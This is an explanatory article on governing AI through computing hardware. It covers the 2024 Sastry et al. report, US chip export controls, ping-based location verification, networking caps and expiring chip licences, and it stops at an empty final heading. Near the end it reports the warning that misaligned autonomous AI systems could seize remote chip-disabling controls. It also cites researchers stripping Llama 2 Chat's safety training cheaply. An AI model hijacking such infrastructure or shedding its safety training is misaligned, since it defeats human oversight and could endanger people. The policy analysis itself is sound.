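# Girish Sastry and co-authors on enforcing AI rules through computing hardware

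## The 2024 report and what it means by enforcement

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers produce a modern AI model by performing an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised processors. They call this computation a training run and the processing power "compute", which covers both the operations and the chips that perform them. Somebody has to manufacture those chips, ship them, install them and power them, and each step gives a government a chance to monitor or intervene.

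In February 2024, when the United States was already restricting sales of advanced chips to China, nineteen researchers published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The report argues that, in general, control over AI chips can strengthen three capacities. Visibility is the ability to find out who is developing and using AI, and how. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, and by whom, by directing compute towards some projects and away from others. Enforcement, the subject here, is the ability to ensure that rules about AI are followed. The report uses "AI chip" to mean a high-end data-centre processor made for AI work, which excludes gaming cards and the processors in phones.

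Girish Sastry, the report's first author, worked at OpenAI when it came out. According to *Girish Sastry*, a profile on the website of the AI safety research programme MATS, Sastry worked on AI forecasting, compute governance and security policy in the company's Policy Research team. Sastry has since become an independent researcher. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, also lists Sastry, a co-author, as an independent researcher.

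The 2024 report is the joint work of nineteen authors rather than Sastry's personal programme. Eight count as primary authors, and Sastry shares the role of corresponding author with Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge. According to a notice on the first page, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Sastry and colleagues write that their views "vary significantly" on which of the policy mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

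Five of the nineteen authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, so readers may suspect that the report serves the company's interests. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise this suspicion themselves in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for GovAI's blog, and call it "healthy". They add that many of the mechanisms have had only "cursory investigation". It isn't obvious which way a bias would push. Limits on very large training runs would restrict a company like OpenAI before almost anyone else, but licensing can also keep smaller competitors out, an objection the full report records.

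### Why chips give regulators a handle

The argument begins with how much hardware the leading models need. Sastry and colleagues cite data from the research group Epoch showing that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chips improved far more slowly, with the computation a dollar could buy doubling every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and connecting them into larger clusters that work as one system. They did this because spending on compute had reliably produced more capable models.

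Sastry and co-authors expect regulators to police some uses of finished models, as they do with most products, but don't think this is enough for the worst risks. Running one copy of a model takes little compute compared with training it, so individual copies are hard to find. Thieves can also steal a model from its developer. And a single use can do disproportionate harm, for instance if someone gets a model to design a pathogen and then circulates the design. They are therefore also interested in the stage before a model exists, and in the inputs to that stage.

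Those inputs are compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. The authors compare them and the finished model by rating each on four properties, using their own judgement.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
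| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

AI supercomputers are detectable because they are so large. One cluster that Amazon's cloud business had announced, with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Buildings on that scale need permits and power connections, and they are visible in satellite images. But the images don't reveal what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centres run ordinary workloads as well. An owner could also hide a data centre underground, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

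Chips are also easy to count, and each type has a known speed, so a regulator can calculate what a cluster is capable of, which nobody can do for the talent of a research team. Sastry and co-authors put an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second and assume that a training run uses 30% of that. At that rate, the 20,000-chip cluster would take roughly 195 days to perform 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government.

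Because the supply chain is concentrated, a rule needs the cooperation of only a few firms. At the time of the report, Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML built. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. By comparison, each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports, had between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

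### Excludability

Enforcement depends most on excludability. Economists call a good excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Chips are excludable because anyone who wants to run a computation must either possess chips or rent time on someone else's, usually a cloud company's. The holder configures the network that carries instructions to the chip and, as the crudest option, can unplug the chip. A hacker may steal some processing time, but the operator can remove the intruder after noticing the extra load. Chips are also rival, because nobody else can use the capacity that a job is occupying.

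Data and algorithms are excludable only while they stay secret. Once a researcher has published a method, others can copy it with almost no effort, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. States then rely on intellectual property law, contracts and criminal penalties, which work badly across borders. Sastry and colleagues also worry that such rules would hold back law-abiding and domestic developers while others ignored them. They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

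A trained model falls between the two. Its owner can keep its weights, the numbers produced by training, on a guarded server, but anyone who obtains them can use the model without paying to train it. The authors see this as the weak spot in their comparison between AI chips and uranium. A state that obtains the design of a nuclear weapon still has to get the material, so leaked designs have often not been enough for proliferation. Someone who obtains a model's weights needs only moderate expertise and modest hardware to use or alter the model. In one case they cite, researchers with $200 and a single graphics processor removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had released. Restricting access to chips can therefore stop people from training a model, but it does very little to control one that is already public.

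The word "excludability" tends to hide the fact that the power to exclude belongs to whoever has the chip. A cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, and a regulator can order it to do so. But if the regulator is worried about the chip's owner, it needs inspectors, courts or some control that stays with the chip after the sale.

All of this could also weaken over time. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and cheaper chips reduce the cost of that compute. If developers learn to split a training run across many small sites, or across thousands of gaming cards, it will lose the bulk that makes it detectable. Some dangerous models may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 required. Sastry and colleagues concede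 these points but reply that as long as more compute produces more ability, the most capable models at any moment will come from a few organisations with very large clusters, which can still be governed.

That reply covers only the newest risks, since a capability that was dangerous at the frontier in one year may be within reach of a small laboratory some years later. The authors accept this and suggest using the delay to build defences. Heim made a related argument in *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, a conference talk given after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an efficient model that alarmed investors. Heim called the advance fairly predictable and rejected the conclusion that compute had stopped mattering.

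### From allocation to enforcement

Although chips are easy to withhold, Sastry and colleagues call allocation, or deciding who gets them, a "blunt tool". They object that to allocate chips well, a regulator has to know in advance which buyers will do harm. Regulators rarely know that, and many buyers are neither wholly safe nor wholly dangerous. A company might rent ten thousand chips, spend most of the year on drug discovery, and spend one month on a training run that breaks a safety law. A regulator deciding at the point of sale can't allow the first use and block the second. Determined buyers who are excluded will also look for ways around the rules.

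Sastry and co-authors want enforcement that still works after the chips have changed hands. They define enforcement as "a regulator's capacity to prevent or respond to violations of rules". This is broader than their wording earlier in the report, which mentions only responding to violations. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a shorter version for the legal site Lawfare, also uses the narrower wording. Courts have always responded to violations, but Sastry and co-authors use "prevent" to mean that the forbidden computation never runs.

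Ordinary enforcement needs no new technology. An agency learns of a violation, perhaps through compulsory reporting by cloud companies, and then fines or prosecutes the offender. It may also punish the offender by cutting off its supply of chips. Sastry and his co-authors acknowledge that allocation and enforcement overlap in this case, and they consider export controls arguably a partial example.

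"Technically-enabled" enforcement, as Sastry and colleagues call it, builds the rule into the computing equipment. They give several reasons for wanting it. Policing AI by physical force, or the threat of it, could become very expensive if the stakes are as high as they fear. An automatic response is also more likely to happen than one that waits for an investigator. Finally, enforcement through the equipment can be selective: a regulator could leave a buyer free to use chips for most purposes and block only training above a certain size, or the joining of many chips into a supercomputer. This selectivity would directly address the problem of the mixed user, provided that the equipment can distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Equipment can measure size but not intent, and Sastry and colleagues say outright that no mechanism separates "good AI" from "bad AI".

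### Hardware, software and four sketches

An engineer can put such a rule into the chip or into the software that runs on it. Hardware is probably harder to tamper with, because advanced chips are difficult to modify for the same reasons they are difficult to manufacture. A hardware rule also keeps working for the life of the chip, wherever it goes and whoever owns it, which matters most when allocation has failed and the wrong person has the chips. Software is far easier to change, which helps a regulator update old thresholds but equally helps an owner remove the restriction. Software may be good enough in a data centre run by a trustworthy cloud company, but the argument for hardware is much stronger when the owner is hostile.

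Sastry and colleagues sketch four mechanisms:

- Under a compute cap, chips could exchange data at full speed only within a small authorised group, so that nobody could link enough of them to train the largest models efficiently.
- Under remote enforcement, each chip would carry a digital licence that a regulator renews from time to time, and the chip would slow down or stop if the licence lapsed.
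- Under multiparty control, a large training run could start only after several separate parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures.
- Under "digital norm enforcement", cloud companies would grant access to large amounts of compute only to customers who comply with certain rules, such as submitting the results of an audit.

Some of these ideas are much closer to practical use than others. Cloud conditions are the closest, since cloud companies already control their customers' access and many run software that enforces rules across a data centre. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote in Lawfare that chips with a built-in limit on networking did not exist, but they thought such chips could be developed. They described multiparty control as more speculative.

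Sastry and colleagues call technically-enabled enforcement "highly speculative". Its feasibility and robustness are unproven, and they offer the mechanisms as directions for investigation, leaving out many of the security and engineering details needed to make any of them work. They expect any technical addition to a chip to bring new security risks. They also don't think the mechanisms could replace inspectors and courts. A limit inside a chip works only while it remains intact, so somebody still has to check that the owner hasn't disabled it, and somebody needs the legal power to act if the owner has.

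## Export controls on AI chips and the problem of knowing where chips go

On 7 October 2022, the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the machines and software China would need to make its own. It updated the rules on 17 October 2023. They cover data-centre hardware but not consumer devices such as gaming cards. In their 2024 report, Sastry and colleagues cite the rules as proof that compute governance is already happening, but add that they don't mean to call it wise or effective.

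Sastry and co-authors class export controls on AI chips mainly as allocation, and only arguably as enforcement. They use the term "negative redistribution" for making it harder for particular countries, such as rivals or states that fail to regulate AI, to acquire compute. Their hesitation to call this enforcement is reasonable, because the controls also block a Chinese university that has never broken any rule about AI, and that is hard to describe as a response to a violation.

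### Rules about buyers

Sastry and co-authors' main criticism is that export controls block harmless work as well as misuse. After a chip has left the country, the exporting government has no reliable way to monitor what the owner computes with it, so a rule against a particular use would be almost impossible to enforce. The government can check the buyer, at least at the moment of sale, so it refuses chips to all countries and organisations that it considers too likely to misuse compute, whatever they meant to do. The work this blocks includes scientific research that might have benefited the country that imposed the controls.

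Sastry and colleagues list further drawbacks of export controls. Chip companies in democracies lose revenue. Tension between governments rises, and China has responded with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. Researchers from certain backgrounds may feel that the rules target them personally. Sastry and colleagues also expect buyers who have lost access to look for alternatives. In the short term, these buyers may smuggle chips, buy uncontrolled ones or rent compute abroad. In the longer term, they have a reason to use larger numbers of weaker chips, and China has a stronger reason to build a supply chain without US involvement. If China succeeded, regulating the few dominant manufacturers would no longer be enough to reach everyone.

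People disagree about how much the controls are to blame for China's push to make its own advanced chips. Some critics think that Washington acted too early and should have kept China dependent on suppliers in democracies. That worry grew in 2023, when Huawei sold phones containing an advanced chip made in China. Sastry and colleagues also cite the analyst Gregory Allen, who replies that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. His reply doesn't settle much by itself, since China could have been pursuing independence for years and still pushed harder after the controls. A better test would be to relax the controls and see whether China eases off, and the United States has since done something close to that.

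### What the United States has allowed since

US policy has changed direction several times since the report came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026.

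Meanwhile the administration loosened the restrictions on China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip though not its newest, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee to the US government. In January 2026 BIS issued new rules under which officials would consider each licence application individually instead of presuming they would refuse it, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. An Associated Press story in Newsday lists the conditions. Nvidia must ensure an adequate supply in the United States, a third party must review the chips before export, and China may import no more than half the number sold to US customers. China also may not use the chips for military purposes. Sastry and colleagues thought a government couldn't police rules about use from a distance, and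 a review before export can't show how the chips are used afterwards.

The newest rule covers rented compute. A Chinese company that can't import a chip may still be able to use one over the internet in a data centre elsewhere. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 report, were among those who proposed in 2023 to close this loophole by making cloud companies identify their large customers. BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

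Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100, at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is under 4% of the 20,000-chip cluster Amazon had announced. Data centres networked to work as a single unit count together, and operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand), but excludes qualifying buyers headquartered in the US.

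A rule like this is more selective than a ban on sales because it doesn't cover small rentals, but it still sorts customers mostly by where their headquarters are and how much they rent. It has an exception for commercial recommenders, the software that chooses what to show a user next, and somebody will have to check that customers who claim the exception are really running a recommender.

### Chinese supply

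Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, judged in February that the H200 sales were failing in their aim of keeping Chinese companies using American chips. In their view, the sales help Chinese companies in the short term to make up a shortage of compute for training frontier models, but don't appear to be changing China's push to make its own chips.

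This gives Allen's reply some support, but less than it seems to. Tang and Tran were writing only weeks after the new rules. One president's permission to sell one kind of chip is also a poor reason to abandon a domestic industry, since Washington could withdraw it. The 2022 controls may have strengthened the push for independence in a way that selling a few chips doesn't undo.

Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said in 2025 that Nvidia's newest chips, which the United States still banned from sale to China, were "still far better than anything that China can produce domestically". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which quotes Miller, also describes Huawei as far behind its US competitors in quality and scale, although China reportedly hoped to triple its production of AI chips in the following year. This evidence suggests that the separate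 supply chain Sastry and colleagues feared was still far from matching the American one in 2025. The gap also helps explain the market for smuggled chips.

### How many chips go astray

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Taiwan that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer quotes the remark and contrasts it with a *Financial Times* investigation, which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia over six months.

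The Russian case works out to about $37,500 a chip. At that price, a billion dollars would buy roughly 27,000 chips, enough to build a cluster larger than Amazon's. Black-market prices vary, and the value may include servers as well as chips, so the true number could easily be half or twice that.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls it "indisputable" that chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, but says the exact volume is unknown. Without a reliable total, nobody can tell what share of China's compute comes from diverted chips, or whether a new enforcement measure has reduced diversion.

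US authorities have hidden location devices in chip shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This can help build a case, but only once officials have a suspect. The researcher Tao Burga told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where an ordinary chip ends up after the first export.

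### Timing a chip's reply

The obvious solution is to have the chip report its location. GPS works badly for this because its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead favours a method based on signal delay, which other writers call ping-based location verification.

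To check where a chip is, a trusted organisation runs a "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a built-in secret key that no other chip has, so the server can tell which chip answered. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

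The real distance will usually be much shorter, since cables take detours and every device on the route adds delay. The owner can also make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it arrive early. A cautious regulator might treat the limit as 1,500 km to allow for a route that runs partly by radio, where signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,000 km from southern China. If it replies to a landmark in the city within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in China on either figure. A 30-millisecond reply is inconclusive, because the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes much of China, or it could be nearby on a slow network. The method has to be much more precise near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule China out.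 IAPS accepts that delay is much less precise than GPS but argues that it's still precise enough for export controls, which seems right for most countries.

The technique requires landmark servers close to the data centres. IAPS researchers, whose estimates Transformer reports, think 100 to 500 new servers would be enough. At about $25,000 each per year, they would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, which is trivial compared with the value of the chips. The researchers think the necessary update to the chips' firmware might cost less than $1 million. Developers have already demonstrated the technique on H100s using ordinary rented cloud servers.

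CSET is more guarded and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They found pinging more robust than other ways of geolocating a chip, and more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail chips in. Only physical inspection was comparably feasible, but it costs more and scales worse. They recommend a central pinging system, with inspectors to follow up the leads.

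They recommend first letting companies choose how to verify chip locations, so that industry can test several methods, and having BIS decide later whether to mandate one. They also want a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after it has changed hands several times. To avoid conflicts of interest, they would have a third party certified by BIS operate the verification servers.

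The study concludes that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and raising costs for smugglers. It also says that the mechanisms have "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. Some are apparent from the design. A smuggler has no reason to let a chip answer pings, so the most suspicious chips will tend not to respond, but neither will chips that are broken, switched off or still in a warehouse. Somebody has to visit to tell them apart. BIS has very few people for this, as Transformer points out, and they would need permission to enter buildings in other countries.

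A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A critic writing for Tech Policy Press gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which would pass the test whether it was running regional cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The remote access rule of November 2026 is meant to address the second case, and it relies on information about customers that a ping can't provide.

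### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's change of course

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of tracking compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, which might include export certificates, authentication software or periodic location checks by a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House, and two months later the White House also told the government to explore location verification in its AI Action Plan. The idea was still a proposal in September 2026, when CSET wrote advice for policymakers who might decide to pursue it.

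Chip companies objected from the start. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to a House committee calling the requirements "burdensome" and asking for a technical review before any legislation. The bill would give manufacturers 180 days after enactment to comply, but major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two or three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the key they would need. If that's correct, manufacturers would only need to update firmware and set up servers, which IAPS thinks could be done in six months.

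The companies also worry about losing customers' trust, which is harder to address with engineering. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and foreign customers who suspect that American chips are being used to monitor them may turn to Huawei. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, points out that the software wouldn't expose what a chip is computing, and that operators already record more revealing data about chips, such as their power consumption. Both points seem sound, but Nvidia could still lose sales to buyers whose suspicions are mistaken. For now, Huawei lags far enough behind Nvidia to limit how many buyers can switch.

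In November 2026, Huang was preparing to face Congress over reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, known as neoclouds, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool, introduced in 2025, lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also said that it would apply the remote access rules worldwide and had "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and how many. Bloomberg described this as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

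Nvidia had also softened its position on smuggling. In 2025 Huang had denied there was any evidence of diversion, but the company now wrote of "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" and promised to keep checking customers' sites after shipment. By writing "possible", Nvidia still left room for a doubt that CSET had dismissed two months earlier.

Fleet Intelligence falls short of what CSET recommended. Nvidia, which profits from the sales, supplies the tool and decides who must use it, whereas CSET wanted an independent operator for the servers. The new requirement applies to neoclouds, and the announcement doesn't extend it to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. Still, the industry argued in 2025 that tracking might be too burdensome to mandate, and Nvidia, its largest company, is now requiring it of some customers.

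## Limits built into chips, and the warning about switching them off remotely

Location checks can help officials find a diverted chip, but they don't stop anyone from using it. Two of the mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues sketch could prevent its use: a cap on networking between chips, and remote enforcement through an expiring licence.

### Capping the size of a cluster

A single H100 would need more than 10,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips. The chips have to keep exchanging results, and the cap slows that exchange between any chip and those outside its authorised group.

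The US government had already shown interest in such limits. When BIS revised its export rules, it asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful models. Ansari (2026) reviews twenty mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and describes one proposal that grew out of this request, which would limit chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second when they communicate outside their group.

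Sastry and colleagues don't specify the size of a group. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that it is 256 chips. With each H100 again running at 30% of its top speed, the group performs about 7.6 × 10^16 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 operations would then take 1.3 billion seconds, or about 42 years, compared with 195 days on 20,000 chips. The same arithmetic gives rough times for some real models, whose training sizes come from Sastry and co-authors and from Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

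| Training run | Operations | Time on 20,000 H100s | Time on 256 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | under 10^23 | under 5 hours | under 16 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6 days | 1.4 years |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 41 days | 8.8 years |
| Reporting threshold in the 2023 US order | 10^26 | 195 days | 42 years |

A cap of this size would leave any single group far short of what the largest training runs need, but it would barely affect someone training a specialised model like AlphaFold 2.

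### How well a cap would hold

The table also shows how better algorithms would weaken the cap. DeepSeek-V3 came out less than two years after GPT-4 and is generally the stronger model, yet DeepSeek trained it with less than a sixth of the operations. A capped group that would have needed most of a decade to train GPT-4 could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in under a year and a half. Faster chips would shorten the time further. To keep up, a regulator would have to keep shrinking the groups, which is difficult if the limit is built into hardware that people have already bought.

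A more direct threat comes from training methods that need less communication. Developers often train several copies of a model, each on different data, and combine what the copies have learned. Traditionally the copies synchronise constantly, but in newer methods, such as the DiLoCo family, each copy works alone for many steps between synchronisations. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that such methods often cut communication by a factor of up to 500. Two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had already trained models with about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. In one of these runs, the copies synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

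Those models did worse on tests than others of similar size, but Kryś and colleagues think it's unclear how well those results indicate the method's potential. Developers have since applied such methods to larger models, including Covenant-72B. Rahman concludes that spreading a large training run over many small sites is feasible, although the amount of hardware it requires rises sharply at the largest scales.

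This is a serious problem for the cap, because the figure of 42 years assumes that each group works alone. If the groups can share a training run with only occasional contact, someone who owns 20,000 capped chips recovers some of the lost speed. A limit of 1 gigabyte per second is also far above the speed of an ordinary internet connection, so it wouldn't have stopped the startups' runs. A regulator could set it lower, but that might severely hamper legitimate scientific computing. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would block the largest training runs and spare other work. He rates caps inside the chip as "speculative", the lowest of four grades of feasibility.

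Some researchers would welcome the cap's failure. BlockTrain, a method for training on networks of consumer hardware, is meant to let small actors produce capable models without a central cluster. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites the four properties that Sastry and co-authors attribute to compute, and presents decentralised training as a direct challenge to the bottleneck they create. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits, including a check on the power of the largest companies, but they warn that a network with no central operator may have no obvious point at which a government could shut it down.

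Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but doesn't reduce how much they need. Large companies can adopt the same methods and will still have more chips. The methods therefore weaken a limit on connecting chips much more than a limit on owning them, and Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant.

A cap would also do little to limit the use of models that are already trained. Copies of a model can answer different users without exchanging data, so their owner could spread them across many small groups of chips. This matters more as developers improve results by using extra compute when a model runs, which Ansari lists as one way capability can grow without a larger training run.

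### A licence that expires

Remote enforcement would cover some of these cases, because it controls each chip and not just the connections between chips. Sastry and colleagues imagine a small extra processor on the chip that holds the licence as a digital certificate. The processor can check the certificate's cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The regulator would decide whether to renew the licence, while the chip's manufacturer could administer the system. The regulator could also change the permitted uses by having new firmware sent to the chip.

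Before renewing a licence, the regulator would want reliable information about the chip. Remote attestation can provide some of it, and the H100 already has a version. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature, and can then send a signed report on its state to a remote verifier. Cloud companies use this to assure customers that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent.

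Sastry and colleagues suggest that licensing could "digitise" export controls. The United States could sell a chip to a Chinese university, license it for computations up to a certain size, and let the licence lapse if the university broke the terms. The rule would apply to uses instead of buyers, which would answer their main objection to export controls.

How far such limits could go depends on what a chip can detect about its own workload. Counting operations looks achievable because H100s already contain performance counters, though Nvidia designed these for debugging rather than to resist tampering by a hostile owner. Checking the content of the work is harder. Ansari cites an assessment led by Heim that detailed verification is "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". The first digital export controls would therefore probably restrict computations by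 size, without distinguishing a university's climate model from a weapons simulation of the same size.

Under "offline licensing", which researchers at RAND have studied, a chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection. It runs on a licence it already holds and needs a new one only when that runs out. In the version Ansari summarises, an expired licence cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip an allowance of operations to use up as it works. If the allowance lasted 30 days, the 195-day run would need six renewals, and a regulator could halt it at any of them. The paper calls this a "pause button" for AI development that would work even after the chips had been sold and installed.

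### What engineers have built

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, compares operating licences for chips to the product keys that unlock paid software, and notes that some companies already use hardware licences of this kind. Intel, for example, sells processors with features that customers pay to activate. But a state that might gain a supercomputer by defeating the lock on AI chips would spend far more on the attempt than a customer trying to get a paid feature for free.

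James Petrie, who defended location checks against the chip industry's objections, proposes a much stronger lock in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). The design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Each block checks the licence independently and disrupts its piece of circuitry when the allowance runs out, so an attacker can't defeat the system at a single point. Ansari estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

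The chip therefore has enough space for the blocks, but Petrie accepts that a faulty one could stop legitimate work, and that outsiders could trust the system only after a detailed investigation of the design, the factory and how the keys were installed.

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes another design, "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" or FlexHEG, which puts the security in one place. A separate processor would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, monitor the instructions and data passing between the chip and the outside world, and enforce whatever rules the authorised parties had agreed. If it detected a break-in, it would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. The design would be open source so that buyers and rival governments could inspect it. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some variant was feasible but expected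 early versions to compromise on security. According to Ansari, nobody has yet published a measurement of how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip.

FlexHEG has got as far as an early prototype, which its developers demonstrated in November 2024. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million that month, a tiny sum for a device that would have to resist national intelligence agencies. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an undated essay on the forum LessWrong, says the technology is not ready for deployment and reports no active FlexHEG projects. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists resistance to state attackers among the open problems, along with protecting owners' secrets and coping with the variety of chips and networks that developers use.

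Ansari places off-switches and secure licences in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype of the necessary quality. One estimate in the review is that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. Until then, many older chips would remain outside the system, a problem that *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also raises. rebuilding.tech's policy proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, therefore recommends phasing in the requirements, starting with location checks.

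### Who else could use the switch

Sastry and colleagues strongly warn that remote enforcement could create serious security risks, threaten privacy, and invite abuse of power. They think it "may only be warranted if the expected harm from AI is extremely high".

If a regulator can disable chips remotely, an attacker who takes over the regulator's system may be able to do so too. Sastry and colleagues mention both malicious people and "misaligned autonomous AI systems", which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Either might use the mechanism to disable or manipulate computing infrastructure, which could cause large financial losses and, in some situations, endanger people. Sastry and colleagues conclude that "if this approach is desirable at all", regulators should confine it to a specific subset of AI development, for example where a rapid response is especially valuable.

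On the security risk, Sastry and co-authors cite *Who Controls the Off Switch?*, a 2010 paper about electricity meters by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of Cambridge. Utilities wanted smart meters that they could read and control remotely, partly to manage supply when demand was high. According to The Register (2010), Anderson warned that the meters would create a "strategic vulnerability", because hackers might use the same controls to switch off parts of the gas or electricity supply. The comparison with chips is a good one, because a utility or regulator might want to cut off a single household or smuggler, while an attacker would want to cut off everybody.

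An expiring licence is somewhat safer than a remote off switch, because an attacker can't stop the chips immediately just by sending a false message. But the chips then depend on licence renewals. An attack on the licensing system, or an ordinary failure that lasted long enough, could stop a hospital's computers as effectively as a malicious command. Longer licences would allow more time to fix the problem, but would also give a rule-breaker more time to finish a training run.

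### The dispute over kill switches

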